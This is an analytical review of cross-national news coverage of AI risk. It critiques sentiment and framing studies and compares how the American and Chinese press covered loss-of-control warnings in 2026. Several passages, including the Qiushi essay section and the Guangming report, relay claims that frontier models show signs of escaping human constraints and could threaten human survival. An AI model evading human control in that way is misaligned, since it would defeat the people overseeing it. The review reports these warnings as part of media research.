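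The "right-leaning" group makes up about 6% of the American sample, and most of its articles came from five news and opinion sites, led by HotAir, NewsBusters and the *Daily Caller*. Fox Business and *Forbes* are in the right-centre group. So the finding may be about a handful of websites that often write about extinction, and it would be rash to extend it to American conservatives or the large conservative broadcasters.

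Politics probably explains little of the regional differences. Right-leaning outlets supplied 12.1% of the European articles and 5.8% of the American ones. If they cover existential risk 2.3 points more often than other outlets, their larger share in Europe would raise the European figure by less than 0.2 points, out of a gap of 2.3. Political leaning within a country seems to matter about as much as nationality, but as a separate influence.

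### Frames and headline sentiment in 12 newspapers

Ittefaq and colleagues (2025), in *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence (AI)*, used the most articles per outlet, more than 3,000 on average. They analysed 38,787 articles from 12 newspapers in 12 countries across the Global North and Global South. They sorted the articles into nine frames and measured the sentiment of the headlines.

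The study uses one newspaper per country, so differences between countries can't be separated from differences between newsrooms. It attributes the contrast between Western and Southeast Asian media to their journalistic cultures. That contrast may well be real, but it could also come from the choice of newspapers or from differences in how people use AI. Farías Mota (2026), in *Weapon, wonder or both?*, puts the AI adoption rate in the Global North at roughly twice that in the South.

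Headline sentiment doesn't show which danger a headline refers to, and even people find some headlines hard to classify. An *El País* headline about artificial intelligence that would detect breast cancer in the poorest women could count as positive for the medical advance or negative for the poverty.

AI coverage also leans positive in other large counts of tone. *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, which covers 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023, reports a tone that is mostly neutral to positive but more reserved in stories on regulation and security. For 2025, the media-monitoring company Carma classed 57% of 12,000 articles from 37 markets as positive and found Europe more cautious, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Carma sells this kind of analysis, but its figures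 are a year newer than those in any of the four main counts.

### AI anxiety in ten newspapers

The anxiety index is meant to capture more than whether coverage is positive or negative. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) defines AI anxiety as the unease caused by presenting AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people. By this definition, a headline that promises miracles can cause as much anxiety as one that predicts doom.

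The researchers chose one national and one regional newspaper from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. They collected 1,682 headlines from June 2022 to May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's release, and translated them into English where necessary. Software then scored each headline on nine features, including whether AI is the grammatical agent, whether it is described as doing something human, how many words refer to the future or to uncertainty, and how few people and places the headline names. The researchers reduced the nine features to three scores using principal component analysis, which combines features that tend to vary together. They then added the three scores and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

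Only one of the nine features directly concerns danger. For that feature, GPT-4o judged whether the headline presented AI as something that could dehumanise us, escape our control, make us obsolete, or serve people who discriminate, kill, deceive or steal. A headline about a machine uprising and one about a deepfake scam therefore receive the same mark. An invented headline such as "Will ChatGPT do your child's homework?" could score quite high overall, because it is a question about the future, addresses the reader and makes ChatGPT the agent. The features also aren't especially consistent with one another. Their reliability, measured by McDonald's omega, was 0.59, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

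After ChatGPT's release, the number of AI headlines rose from 273 to 1,409, and the index rose by 10.6% overall. It fell by 6.8% in the national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the regional ones. *El País* was the only national paper where it rose, by 12.9%. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers which had hardly covered AI before lacked the expertise to cover it calmly when it suddenly became popular.

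The 61.4% greatly overstates the change, because the mix of regional newspapers also changed. *La Voz de Galicia*, in northwestern Spain, had the lowest anxiety scores in the study. It published 79 AI headlines in the first six months, and the growth rates given for each group imply a regional total of about 102. After the release, its share of the regional headlines fell from about 77% to 32%. If its headlines always scored 2 and those of the other regional papers always scored 4, this shift alone would raise the regional average from 2.46 to 3.36, or 37%, with no change in any newspaper's score.

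Anxiety increased within individual regional papers, but some of the comparisons rest on very few headlines. The totals and growth rates imply that *Münchner Merkur* had about five AI headlines before ChatGPT and the *Manchester Evening News* only one. The most reliable regional result is probably the 59% rise at *La Voz de Galicia*, which published AI headlines steadily throughout. That rise is hard to explain by inexperience, since the paper had covered AI more than any other regional paper.

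Over the whole year, the *Manchester Evening News*, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* had the highest scores. Sanguinetti and Palomo suspect that coverage is more sensational in English-speaking countries. Headline conventions could also explain the scores, since British and American websites may use more questions and address the reader more often on every subject. Nobody has applied the index to headlines on other subjects to check this.

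The index is a poor guide to coverage of catastrophic risk in particular. It began to fall in both groups in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, even though warnings about loss of control were reaching far more readers than before. The sample ends on 31 May, a day after the extinction statement came out.

### Comparing the four counts

The four studies agree that newspapers wrote much more about AI as the technology spread. The two that looked at specific harms, both by Allaham's team, found that journalists dealt mainly with jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination. These two studies share a database, a period and many outlets, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Outlets in the same country also differ a lot. In Germany, the anxiety index fell by 20% at the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and rose by 19% at *Münchner Merkur*, though the Munich figure starts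 from those five headlines.

For catastrophic risk, the results can't be put side by side, because each team measured something different.

| Study | What the figures describe | Nearest measure of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Articles that describe a harm | Existential risks, without weapons or major accidents |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Articles that describe a harm | AI safety, mixed with ordinary malfunctions |
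| Ittefaq and colleagues, 12 countries | All AI articles, and their headlines | Negative headlines, whatever the danger |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo, five countries | Headlines about AI | One of nine features, mixed with misuse and obsolescence |

A newer study, *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (Ahmad, Arif and colleagues, 2026), examined media in 19 countries and divided the threats from deepfakes into political, ethical, legal, social, security and economic ones. These categories suit its subject but match none of the four schemes above.

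The choice of category can reverse a ranking. Existential risks made up a larger share in the mostly British European sample than in the mostly American sample from North America (9.0% against 6.7%). In the six-country study, however, AI safety was slightly more common in American articles than in British ones (20.1% against 18.9%). Both results come from the same team, database and 34-month period, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether British or American journalists warn more about catastrophe.

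## Testing whether AI news is gloomier than other news

To tell whether journalists are alarmed about AI or just publish a lot of bad news, researchers need to compare AI articles with articles on other subjects from the same outlets, measured in the same way. Counting AI articles isn't enough. Ittefaq and colleagues compared the sentiment of AI headlines in 12 countries, but a difference between countries in AI headlines alone is consistent with either explanation.

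Economists have used this design on pandemic news. In *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?*, Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook (2020) classified 91% of COVID-19 stories from major American outlets as negative, compared with 54% from major English-language outlets elsewhere. In pre-2020 stories on other subjects, the American outlets were only modestly more negative than the others. Most of the extra negativity in American coverage therefore seemed specific to COVID-19. For AI, Piper and Pearman found nearly the reverse.

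### How the comparison works

The study had five steps:

1. Piper and Pearman searched a news database for "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in 12 English-language outlets, from January 2022 to early September 2024. This returned 48,201 articles.
2. GPT-4o named the three central topics of each article. The researchers kept the 8,924 articles that had AI among those topics. On 100 articles that people had labelled, this filter had an F1 of 0.85.
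3. From the rejected articles, they drew 1,000 at random for each of four regions. These 4,000 comparison articles brought the total to 12,924.
4. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each read every article. They wrote its moral (the general lesson a reader might take from it) in one sentence, reduced the moral to a few keywords and labelled the sentiment negative, neutral or positive. Each article received one of eight prompt variations at random, to keep any single wording from driving the results.
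5. The researchers used regressions to compare the regions while allowing for differences between the two models and the eight prompts.

The North American outlets are *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. *China Daily* and the *South China Morning Post* represent China, and *The Times of India*, *Hindustan Times* and *The Hindu* represent India. The Middle Eastern outlets are *The National*, *Gulf News* and Al Jazeera English, all based in the Gulf. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, 92% of the Middle Eastern articles were Israeli, so "Middle Eastern" refers to different media in the two studies.

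### Negativity in four regions

The table shows the results of the first regression, which estimates how likely an article is to get each sentiment label, given its region and whether it is about AI. Piper and Pearman report only the range for the three regions outside North America, but their published coefficients show which figure belongs to which region. The ratios in the last two columns also come from those coefficients.

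| Region | Negative, AI articles | Negative, other articles | Positive articles per negative one, AI | Positive articles per negative one, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| China | 12.8% | 24.5% | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Middle East | 14.7% | About 22% | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| India | About 14% | 14.9% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

AI news was no gloomier than the comparison articles in any of the four regions, which is good evidence that the 33.1% does not reflect a fear of AI particular to Americans.

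In the North American articles, the balance of positive to negative coverage was almost the same for AI as for other subjects (p = 0.53 for the difference). The comparison articles were more often negative than the AI articles, but also more often positive, because fewer were neutral. It would therefore be too strong to say that North American journalists cover AI more favorably than other subjects.

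Chinese outlets published about four positive articles for every negative one on AI, compared with 2.4 on other subjects. China is the only region where this shift differs detectably from the shift in North America. As a result, the gap in negativity between North America and China was about four percentage points wider for AI than for other subjects. The gap between North America and India was about seven points narrower. Treating the rest of the world as a single group would hide both differences.

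### What counts as other news

The comparison articles all came up in a search for "AI", either because they mentioned it in passing or because the letters stood for something else, such as Air India. Piper and Pearman chose them to match the AI articles as closely as possible in section, length and industry, rather than at random. This allows a close comparison with similar stories, but a story about a retailer's profits that mentions AI once is weak evidence of how the same newspaper covers murders or floods.

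The sentiment question is a bigger worry. One of the two printed versions reads: "Is AI positively, negatively, or neutrally represented in this story?" The other is also about the tone or stance of AI. Neither version makes sense for an article on Air India. If the models took the question literally, the 40.8% would measure how journalists portray AI when they mention it in passing, and North American journalists would look hostile to AI even in stories about something else. That would nearly reverse the study's conclusion.

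GPT-4o and Gemini probably didn't take the prompt literally. They seem to have judged the tone of the whole story when it barely mentioned AI. A passing mention of AI should usually be neutral, so literal answers would have produced more neutral labels in the comparison set than in AI news. The coefficients imply fewer in all four regions, including about 31% against 42% in North America and about 18% against 35% in China.

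Even so, the scores for the two sets may measure slightly different things. A story about two AI companies suing each other could be negative as a story but neutral about AI. *Large Scale Narrative Messaging around Climate Change* (Zhou, Hobson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of climate news from the same university, avoided this problem by asking GPT-4 whether the story itself was more negative or positive, from 1 to 5. That wording would suit AI and non-AI articles equally well.

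The choice of comparison may also explain why the American press looked only modestly gloomy outside COVID-19 news and very gloomy outside AI news. Sacerdote and colleagues compared American outlets with English-language outlets in general and counted negative words, while Piper and Pearman compared them with outlets in China, India and the Gulf and used language models. The two studies also cover different dates. According to *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, headlines in popular American outlets grew steadily more negative between 2000 and 2019, so a baseline from an earlier period can make any new subject seem unusually negative, but Piper and Pearman's two sets come from the same 32 months.

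### Cautionary morals and the problem of over-adjustment

Because an article can be negative without warning about anything, Piper and Pearman measured warnings more directly with a list of 13 cautionary keywords, including "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "responsibility". Their second regression uses only the AI articles and estimates the chance that a model assigned an article at least one of these keywords. The estimated chance was about 58% in North America, 47% in the Middle East, 42% in India and 39% in China. The average gap between North America and the other regions was 15.1 percentage points.

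A third regression added the sentiment label, so it compared articles with the same label. The gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 when the researchers left out each newspaper in turn, and it remained positive for each model separately. Middle Eastern outlets no longer differed detectably from North American ones, but the odds of a cautionary keyword were still about 35% lower in the Chinese outlets and 21% lower in the Indian ones.

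In their abstract, Piper and Pearman say that general negativity in North American news "largely" explains its cautionary stories about AI. The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 can't establish that, because the third regression contains no comparison articles and its sentiment label describes how each article portrays AI. The regression shows that North American articles contain more warnings largely because they present AI more negatively, and an unusual fear of AI would produce the same result.

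The more serious objection is that controlling for sentiment can over-adjust, removing part of the effect under study. An article warning that companies may lose control of their AI systems will usually be negative because of that warning. If all the cautionary articles were negative and no others were, controlling for sentiment would reduce the estimated gap to zero, even if North American newspapers published three times as many warnings as everyone else.

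Over-adjustment can enlarge an estimated effect as well as shrink it. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which more educated women had a risk of breast cancer two percentage points higher than other women. When they controlled for smoking, the difference rose to 13 points. Education reduces smoking and smoking raises the risk, so the adjustment removed a pathway that had been lowering the total effect. Over-adjustment moves an estimate towards zero when the removed pathway and the remaining ones have effects in the same direction.

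North American articles are more negative, and negative articles are more often cautionary. The 5.0-point gap that remains after accounting for negativity is in the same direction. If a cautious press differs from others partly by being more negative, then 5.0 points understates the whole difference and 15.1 is the better estimate.

A second bias probably pushes the estimate down further. Suppose Indian newspapers cover AI negatively only after something terrible happens, while American ones also do so after minor failures. The negative Indian articles would then be about worse events on average, and coverage of worse events contains more warnings. Comparing negative articles would therefore make the American ones look less cautionary than they would if both presses covered the same events.

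A better test would check whether North American outlets are also more cautionary in articles on other subjects, and by how much. The closer that gap is to the roughly 15 points found in AI news, the less the difference has to do with AI. The paper doesn't report this figure, but it could be calculated from the annotations Piper and Pearman have released, because the two models also extracted moral keywords from the 4,000 comparison articles. For now, the evidence that general negativity explains the tone of AI news is much stronger than the evidence that it explains the warnings.

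### Morals written by language models

GPT-4o and Gemini often extracted different lessons from the news. Piper and Pearman measured the overlap between the two models' keyword rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.32 for the top ten keywords and 0.40 for the top hundred. Gemini also assigned cautionary keywords much more often. The coefficients imply that it gave one to about 67% of North American AI articles, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a gap about as wide as the one between North America and China.

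This matters less than it might seem because both models analyzed every article. A model that finds caution everywhere raises the figures for all regions and may not change the gaps between them. Human raters also judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant. But many different keywords can be relevant to one article. When Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick the most fitting moral for a news story from three options, the workers agreed barely more often than chance.

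A model may also understate the cultural differences that such a study is looking for. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) gave 14 plot summaries to readers from 14 language and country groups and collected 588 morals. The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini wrote for the same summaries in the same languages varied much less between languages. For one story, "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. Piper and Pearman cite this work as evidence that the method is robust across cultures, which is a generous reading because the models' morals, though plausible, kept repeating the same widely shared values.

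In news, that habit would probably make regional differences look smaller than they are rather than create false ones. It could also make coverage in every region look more cautious than it is, because the list of cautionary words includes "justice", "fairness", "trust" and "security".

### English-language outlets in China

The special treatment of AI in the Chinese sample comes from only two outlets, and one of them, *China Daily*, addresses foreign readers. Zhang and Shaw, in *Xi–Biden Summit coverage*, contrast it with the *People's Daily*, which publishes in Chinese, mainly for domestic readers. The China Media Project, which monitors the country's media, notes that *China Daily* lists external communication among its political responsibilities. Publishing good news about Chinese AI could be part of that responsibility.

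*Seeing Bias at a Glance* (2025), which scored headlines from four state-backed English-language news sites in China, gives some idea of how such a mission affects sentiment. On *China Daily*'s site, headlines in the domestic section were far more often positive than negative, and those in the world section were more often negative. If *China Daily*'s AI articles are mostly about Chinese companies and its other articles range more widely, AI would look favoured simply because it is domestic news.

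The mix of outlets probably biases the comparison in the other direction. *China Daily* supplied 42% of the Chinese AI articles but 58% of the comparison articles. If its coverage is more positive than the other newspaper's, its extra weight made news on other subjects look more positive, and AI coverage compares even more favorably than the table suggests.

Zhou and colleagues compared about 15,000 climate articles from 2023, drawn from English-language North American outlets and Mandarin-language outlets. The North American articles leaned towards crisis and the individual, while the Mandarin ones leaned towards development and cooperation. Piper and Pearman found a similar contrast in AI news, where keywords such as "development", "cooperation" and "competitiveness" were less typical of North America than of the other regions. The contrast therefore also appears outside AI news, and it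 probably isn't just an effect of writing for foreigners. However, the climate study had no comparison set, and it can't show whether the domestic Chinese press covers AI more favourably than other subjects.

### From caution to catastrophe

None of the 13 cautionary keywords refers specifically to extinction, mass harm or loss of human control. A model could give the keyword "responsibility" to both a warning about human extinction and a report on a bank's careless use of customer data. It could also give "trust" or "security" to a favourable article about software that catches fraud. The list omits "skepticism", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", four of the words most typical of North American AI coverage.

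The industries covered give a rough idea of what the negative North American coverage was about. Articles involving politics were the most negative, and those on media, entertainment and law also leaned negative. Articles on healthcare, semiconductors, retail and finance were generally more positive. That pattern fits worries about deepfakes, copyright and lawsuits at least as well as worries about human extinction.

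## American and Chinese coverage of AI and of each other

The common claim that each country's press portrays the other country as the reckless or threatening party in AI, and its own AI as benign or defensive, fits Chinese state media fairly well but American news organisations only partly. Some Chinese state media now also warn that humans could lose control of AI, whoever builds it. American news organisations do report Chinese AI as a threat, but they also carry many warnings about American AI companies.

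Tone scores can't test the claim because they don't record whose AI an article is about. Suppose a newspaper publishes 80 articles on domestic AI, of which 30% are negative, and 20 on a rival country's AI, of which 75% are negative. Overall, 39% of its AI articles are negative. A newspaper with no national bias would get the same score if 39% of its articles on each country's AI were negative.

*China Daily*'s headlines are far more positive about China than about the rest of the world, so its harsh coverage of American AI could reflect how it covers America in general. A proper test would record the nationality and role of the AI in each article, then make the same comparison for other subjects.

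### Paired newspaper studies

*A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) comes closest to comparing American and Chinese coverage of AI and of each other. It examines how two English-language newspapers, *The Washington Post* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, framed the United States and China in news about AI. The two papers portrayed AI's potential and versatility similarly, but its risks and conflicts differently. *The Washington Post* appeared more critical of AI, while the *South China Morning Post* presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence.

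This supports only part of the claim. The Hong Kong paper's coverage is favourable in roughly the way the claim predicts. But the American newspaper is more critical of AI, and much of the AI it covers is presumably American, so it does not seem to be presenting American AI as benign.

The *South China Morning Post* is also a poor substitute for the newspapers that people in mainland China read. It writes in English for a business-minded and partly foreign readership, and its owner, Alibaba, develops AI models. Its readership or its ownership could explain an emphasis on growth. Ownership can't fully explain it, though, because *The Washington Post* belongs to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which also develops AI. Piper and Pearman's study also includes the *South China Morning Post* as one of its two Chinese outlets, so the two findings of favourable Chinese coverage are not fully independent.

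In *AI anxiety?* (2023), Wang, Downey and Yang studied more newspapers, nine from Britain, China and India, but none from the United States. They treated AI as a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of the future society that a technology is supposed to bring about. They asked whether that picture depends on a country's economy, politics and culture, and whether it changes over time. They used a topic model to find the narratives in the coverage rather than starting from a fixed list of dangers.

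Topic modeling is useful for finding themes that nobody anticipated, but it is bad at identifying who gets the blame. Standard topic models ignore word order, so they can't distinguish "America threatens China" from "China threatens America". A topic containing words such as "chips", "race" and "Beijing" could come from articles that accuse either country.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to political and cultural context. That explanation is reasonable, but three countries are too few to identify a cause, because Britain, China and India differ in income, language, industry and press freedom.

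India is the most informative of the three. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, a later study of British, American, Chinese and Indian newspapers, found that the British and American ones focused on risks such as job loss, while the Chinese and Indian ones emphasized other things. The Indian outlets in Piper and Pearman's study were also about as upbeat about AI as the Chinese ones. Most Indian newspapers are privately owned, and no propaganda department tells them how to cover technology, so optimistic AI coverage doesn't require one. The optimism may still have different causes in the two countries, because only the Indian outlets were as upbeat about other subjects as they were about AI.

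American coverage used to fit the claim better. Chuan and colleagues found that five American newspapers discussed the benefits of AI more often than its risks between 2009 and 2018. National rivalry was already a theme then. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched 7.9 million articles, published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, for descriptions of AI as a competition. CSET's *Contending Frames* compares this frame with others, including "Killer Robots" and "World Without Work". Treating competition as a separate frame is useful because an article can present China as a rival without accusing anybody of recklessness, for example by describing brilliant Chinese engineers overtaking Silicon Valley.

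Some of the newer comparative research does not examine news articles. *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, by Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, compares visions of AI among stakeholders from industry, government, academia, media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany. None of these studies covers the autumn of 2026, when American executives and the US and Chinese governments argued in public about whether to slow AI down. The evidence for that period consists of individual articles, which can show what each country's press was willing to publish but not how often.

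### How the Chinese press is directed

The Communist Party controls some Chinese news organisations more tightly than others. *People's Daily* and the theory journal *Qiushi* are organs of its Central Committee, and Xinhua is the state news agency. *Global Times*, a more combative tabloid, belongs to *People's Daily*. Commercial outlets earn their own money and can report quite freely on business and technology, but they need licences and must follow guidance from the Party's propaganda departments, which may tell editors to play a story down, leave it out or use only Xinhua's version. Most websites can republish political news only from approved outlets.

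Many outlets therefore publish identical text without each having formed a view about AI. On 17 July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI was like a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can gallop a thousand *li* in a day, and that it should run both fast and steadily. The next day a Guangzhou newspaper's website carried a commentary on the metaphor by Xinhua (新华社), *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026). The commentary warned that without reins the horse might turn wild and escape human control, and called for timely measures against loss of control.

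The commentary doesn't mention the United States. PBS, the American public broadcaster, reported the same speech under a headline that paired Xi's call for global efforts to guide AI with his criticism of American curbs on sharing technology. Commentaries and news reports have different purposes, which partly explains the difference, but someone who read only the commentary would not have learned about the dispute.

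Editors can also change what foreigners have written. In May 2023, *Global Times* translated a *New York Times* essay on America's need for Chinese scientists without the writer's permission. The writer later compared the two versions line by line in ChinaFile's *The Global Times Translated My Op-Ed. Here's What They Changed* (2023). Most of the changes removed or softened criticism of China. The essay was about universities, but editors could do the same to an American warning about AI that criticised laboratories in both countries.

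Some Chinese hostility to American AI arises without government direction. On 13 September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translated parts of it. Liu broke off a passage about communism because he was worried about the censors, then wrote that he especially didn't want the American company Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He feared a future in which a few companies keep the best systems for a tiny minority. A censor might well have approved of his remarks about Anthropic, but nothing suggests that anybody told him to write them.

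Chinese outlets aimed at foreign readers, such as *China Daily* and the English edition of *Global Times*, answer to the same authorities but can discuss the domestic press more openly. Sixth Tone, an English-language site owned by a state media group in Shanghai, ran an article on whether news outlets were telling the public enough about the risks of algorithms and holding their developers to account.

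### Each country's AI as a threat to the other

American news about Chinese AI is often about theft. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. The developers allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. American AI is the victim in this story, which is consistent with the claim. But the Associated Press (2026) opened its report with China's rejection of the charge and attributed the accusation to the agencies throughout, so the hostile language came from officials, not the reporter.

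In 2026, the American newspaper *Newsday* ran a column by Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke titled *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* According to the description beneath the headline, Beijing saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Two weeks earlier, Thorbecke had argued in *The Straits Times* that China should work with other countries on the threats both sides recognise (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026).

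In September, a Shanghai news platform published Zhou Li's (周力, 2026) essay *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*. Zhou contrasts Chinese companies, which let anyone download their leading models, with American companies, which keep theirs closed and charge for access. The essay describes the United States as treating AI as a national-security tool and cites foreign media reports that it used AI to select targets in Iran. It describes China as giving equal weight to development and governance and sharing its technology with the world. Zhou also mentions that the American company Meta had just released an open version of its strongest model, which slightly weakens the contrast between the two countries' companies.

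Chinese state media have also interpreted American interest in safety as a sign of weakness. Asia Times reported that state media and commentators said in the summer of 2026 that the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

A news outlet can describe a rival country's AI as dangerous without being biased. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported Chinese alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at breaking into software and that Washington had barred foreigners from using. Chinese officials had good reason to worry about a hacking tool that only their rival could use. To show bias, a study would have to compare how each country's press covers similar facts about its own country, such as a Chinese model with similar hacking skills. Zhou treats a Chinese model's win over Mythos on one cybersecurity test purely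 as an achievement.

### "Fear-mongering" in September 2026

Over the weekend of 12–13 September 2026, the heads of three American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. On Monday 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance.

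It isn't clear which fear Guo meant. Besides the call to slow down, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) gives only one piece of context, Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. That suggests Guo was objecting at least partly to fear of China. An English-language *Global Times* article published the same day, Chen (2026), makes that objection explicit in its headline, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Chen also writes that a winner in the AI race would not escape the shared risks, which is close to what the American executives were saying.

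Foreign reporters tended to write that China had dismissed fear of AI. ABC News Australia's headline, republished by Watching America as *China Has Slammed the US for 'Fearmongering' around AI* (2026), uses "fearmongering" in that sense but adds that Beijing is concerned too. Both readings have some support. China rejected the proposed slowdown, but coding Guo's remark as a denial of catastrophic risk would go beyond the text.

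China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay on AI risks the day before. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, counted six principal risks in the essay, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Chen warned that hostile use of AI could endanger the country's institutions and ideology and expose weaknesses in critical systems, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, noted that Chen put deepfakes and influence operations first and cyber threats second, and didn't mention human extinction.

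In the spy chief's account, the danger comes from people who use AI against China. The account doesn't mention extinction, but this is weak evidence about what the rest of the government thinks, because a spy chief can be expected to write about hostile foreigners. Louis Puel's French magazine article *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) makes a related argument, describing China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

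Foreign coverage that month rarely made China look reckless. More often, reporters described a government that was worried about different things:

- AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers had warned about.
- Lily Kuo of *The New York Times*, in a report that Singapore's main daily reprinted as The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), imagined Beijing's answer to a rogue AI: pull the plug, black out the internet and haul in whoever was responsible.
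- A Pakistani newspaper quoted an analyst who thought China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. But The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) also reported that Beijing had just updated its own framework for AI risks.

Opposition to restraining AI came from both countries. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, while Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook". In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) observed that an American president had sided with Beijing against restraint. An American newspaper that reported Amodei's warnings and Trump's reply was covering a domestic dispute in which any reckless party was also American.

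### Loss of control for domestic and foreign readers

Chinese readers encounter the idea that AI could destroy humanity. On 10 September 2026, the state news site Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report on three Anthropic researchers who had warned that uncontrolled AI could do so within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation. The report states the danger plainly but presents it as foreign news about foreigners' fears. Its headline calls it a "doomsday warning" from an American researcher, and the text adds that the researchers did not describe the threat as imminent.

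*People's Daily* published Peng Fei and Zeng Yi (彭飞, 曾毅, 2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, in January. Peng, a commentator for the paper, asks Zeng, a prominent Chinese AI safety researcher, why the whole world is paying attention to superintelligence. Peng opens by contrasting superintelligence with human-level AI, which people discuss with enthusiasm.

The most direct call to slow down was in English. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that moving a little more slowly was better than a rush that could leave humanity in an irreversible and perilous situation. It placed a greater responsibility on countries with advanced AI, which could include China, though a foreign reader might well take it as advice to the United States. Seven months later, China's foreign ministry rejected a slowdown that Americans had proposed.

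*China Daily* has published differing views on AI risk. *Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, January 2026) proposed that AI systems help identify risks while humans set the goals and make the final decisions, and that international cooperation start with technical safety standards. Another *China Daily* commentary, reprinted abroad in *Dawn* as *How humans can control risks arising from AI*, acknowledged significant risks but dismissed artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks) as a vague concept.

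Domestic and foreign readers have both read that AI could escape human control and that the American response is self-serving, so the split between them is less clear than one might expect. The coverage seems to differ more in the remedy it proposes. The English-language articles ask other countries to cooperate or slow down, while Xinhua's domestic commentary presents Xi's four proposals as the answer. This comparison uses only a handful of articles on loss of control, and a systematic sample could easily change the result.

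Chinese interest in the subject predated 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), compiled by the American AI safety organisation MIRI, includes official statements dating back to the national AI plan of 2017. Sheehan (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment, described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community discussed safety, though he thought the government's concerns were still tied to geopolitical competition. In July 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the Shanghai conference that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Dong (2025) wrote in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that Chinese and foreign policymakers "nodded gravely", but doubted that the apparent consensus was very deep.

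### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing writes in one sentence that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that major risks to human survival might even arise.

The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, is slightly ambiguous. Some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). An intelligence explosion normally means that AI improves itself faster and faster. This stricter meaning fits the rest of the essay, because Qing has already described advanced AI agents that show signs of continuous self-evolution.

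The warning about loss of control comes last in a list of cross-border dangers, after deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing presents it as more alarming than the others, but gives it far less space and doesn't mention it again in those terms.

Qing never says whose models have begun to escape. In the next paragraph, Qing cites the World Bank as saying that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the dangerous models are mostly American. Qing treats the threat to survival as universal, but later blames other countries, identified only as "individual countries", for export controls and exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations, and argues that their conduct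 has made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment.

The essay's remedies are mild compared with the threat. Qing wants AI to stay under human control at all times and calls for safety red lines, risk warnings and emergency response systems, but does not call for a slowdown. Qing also wants room for industry to experiment, and suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

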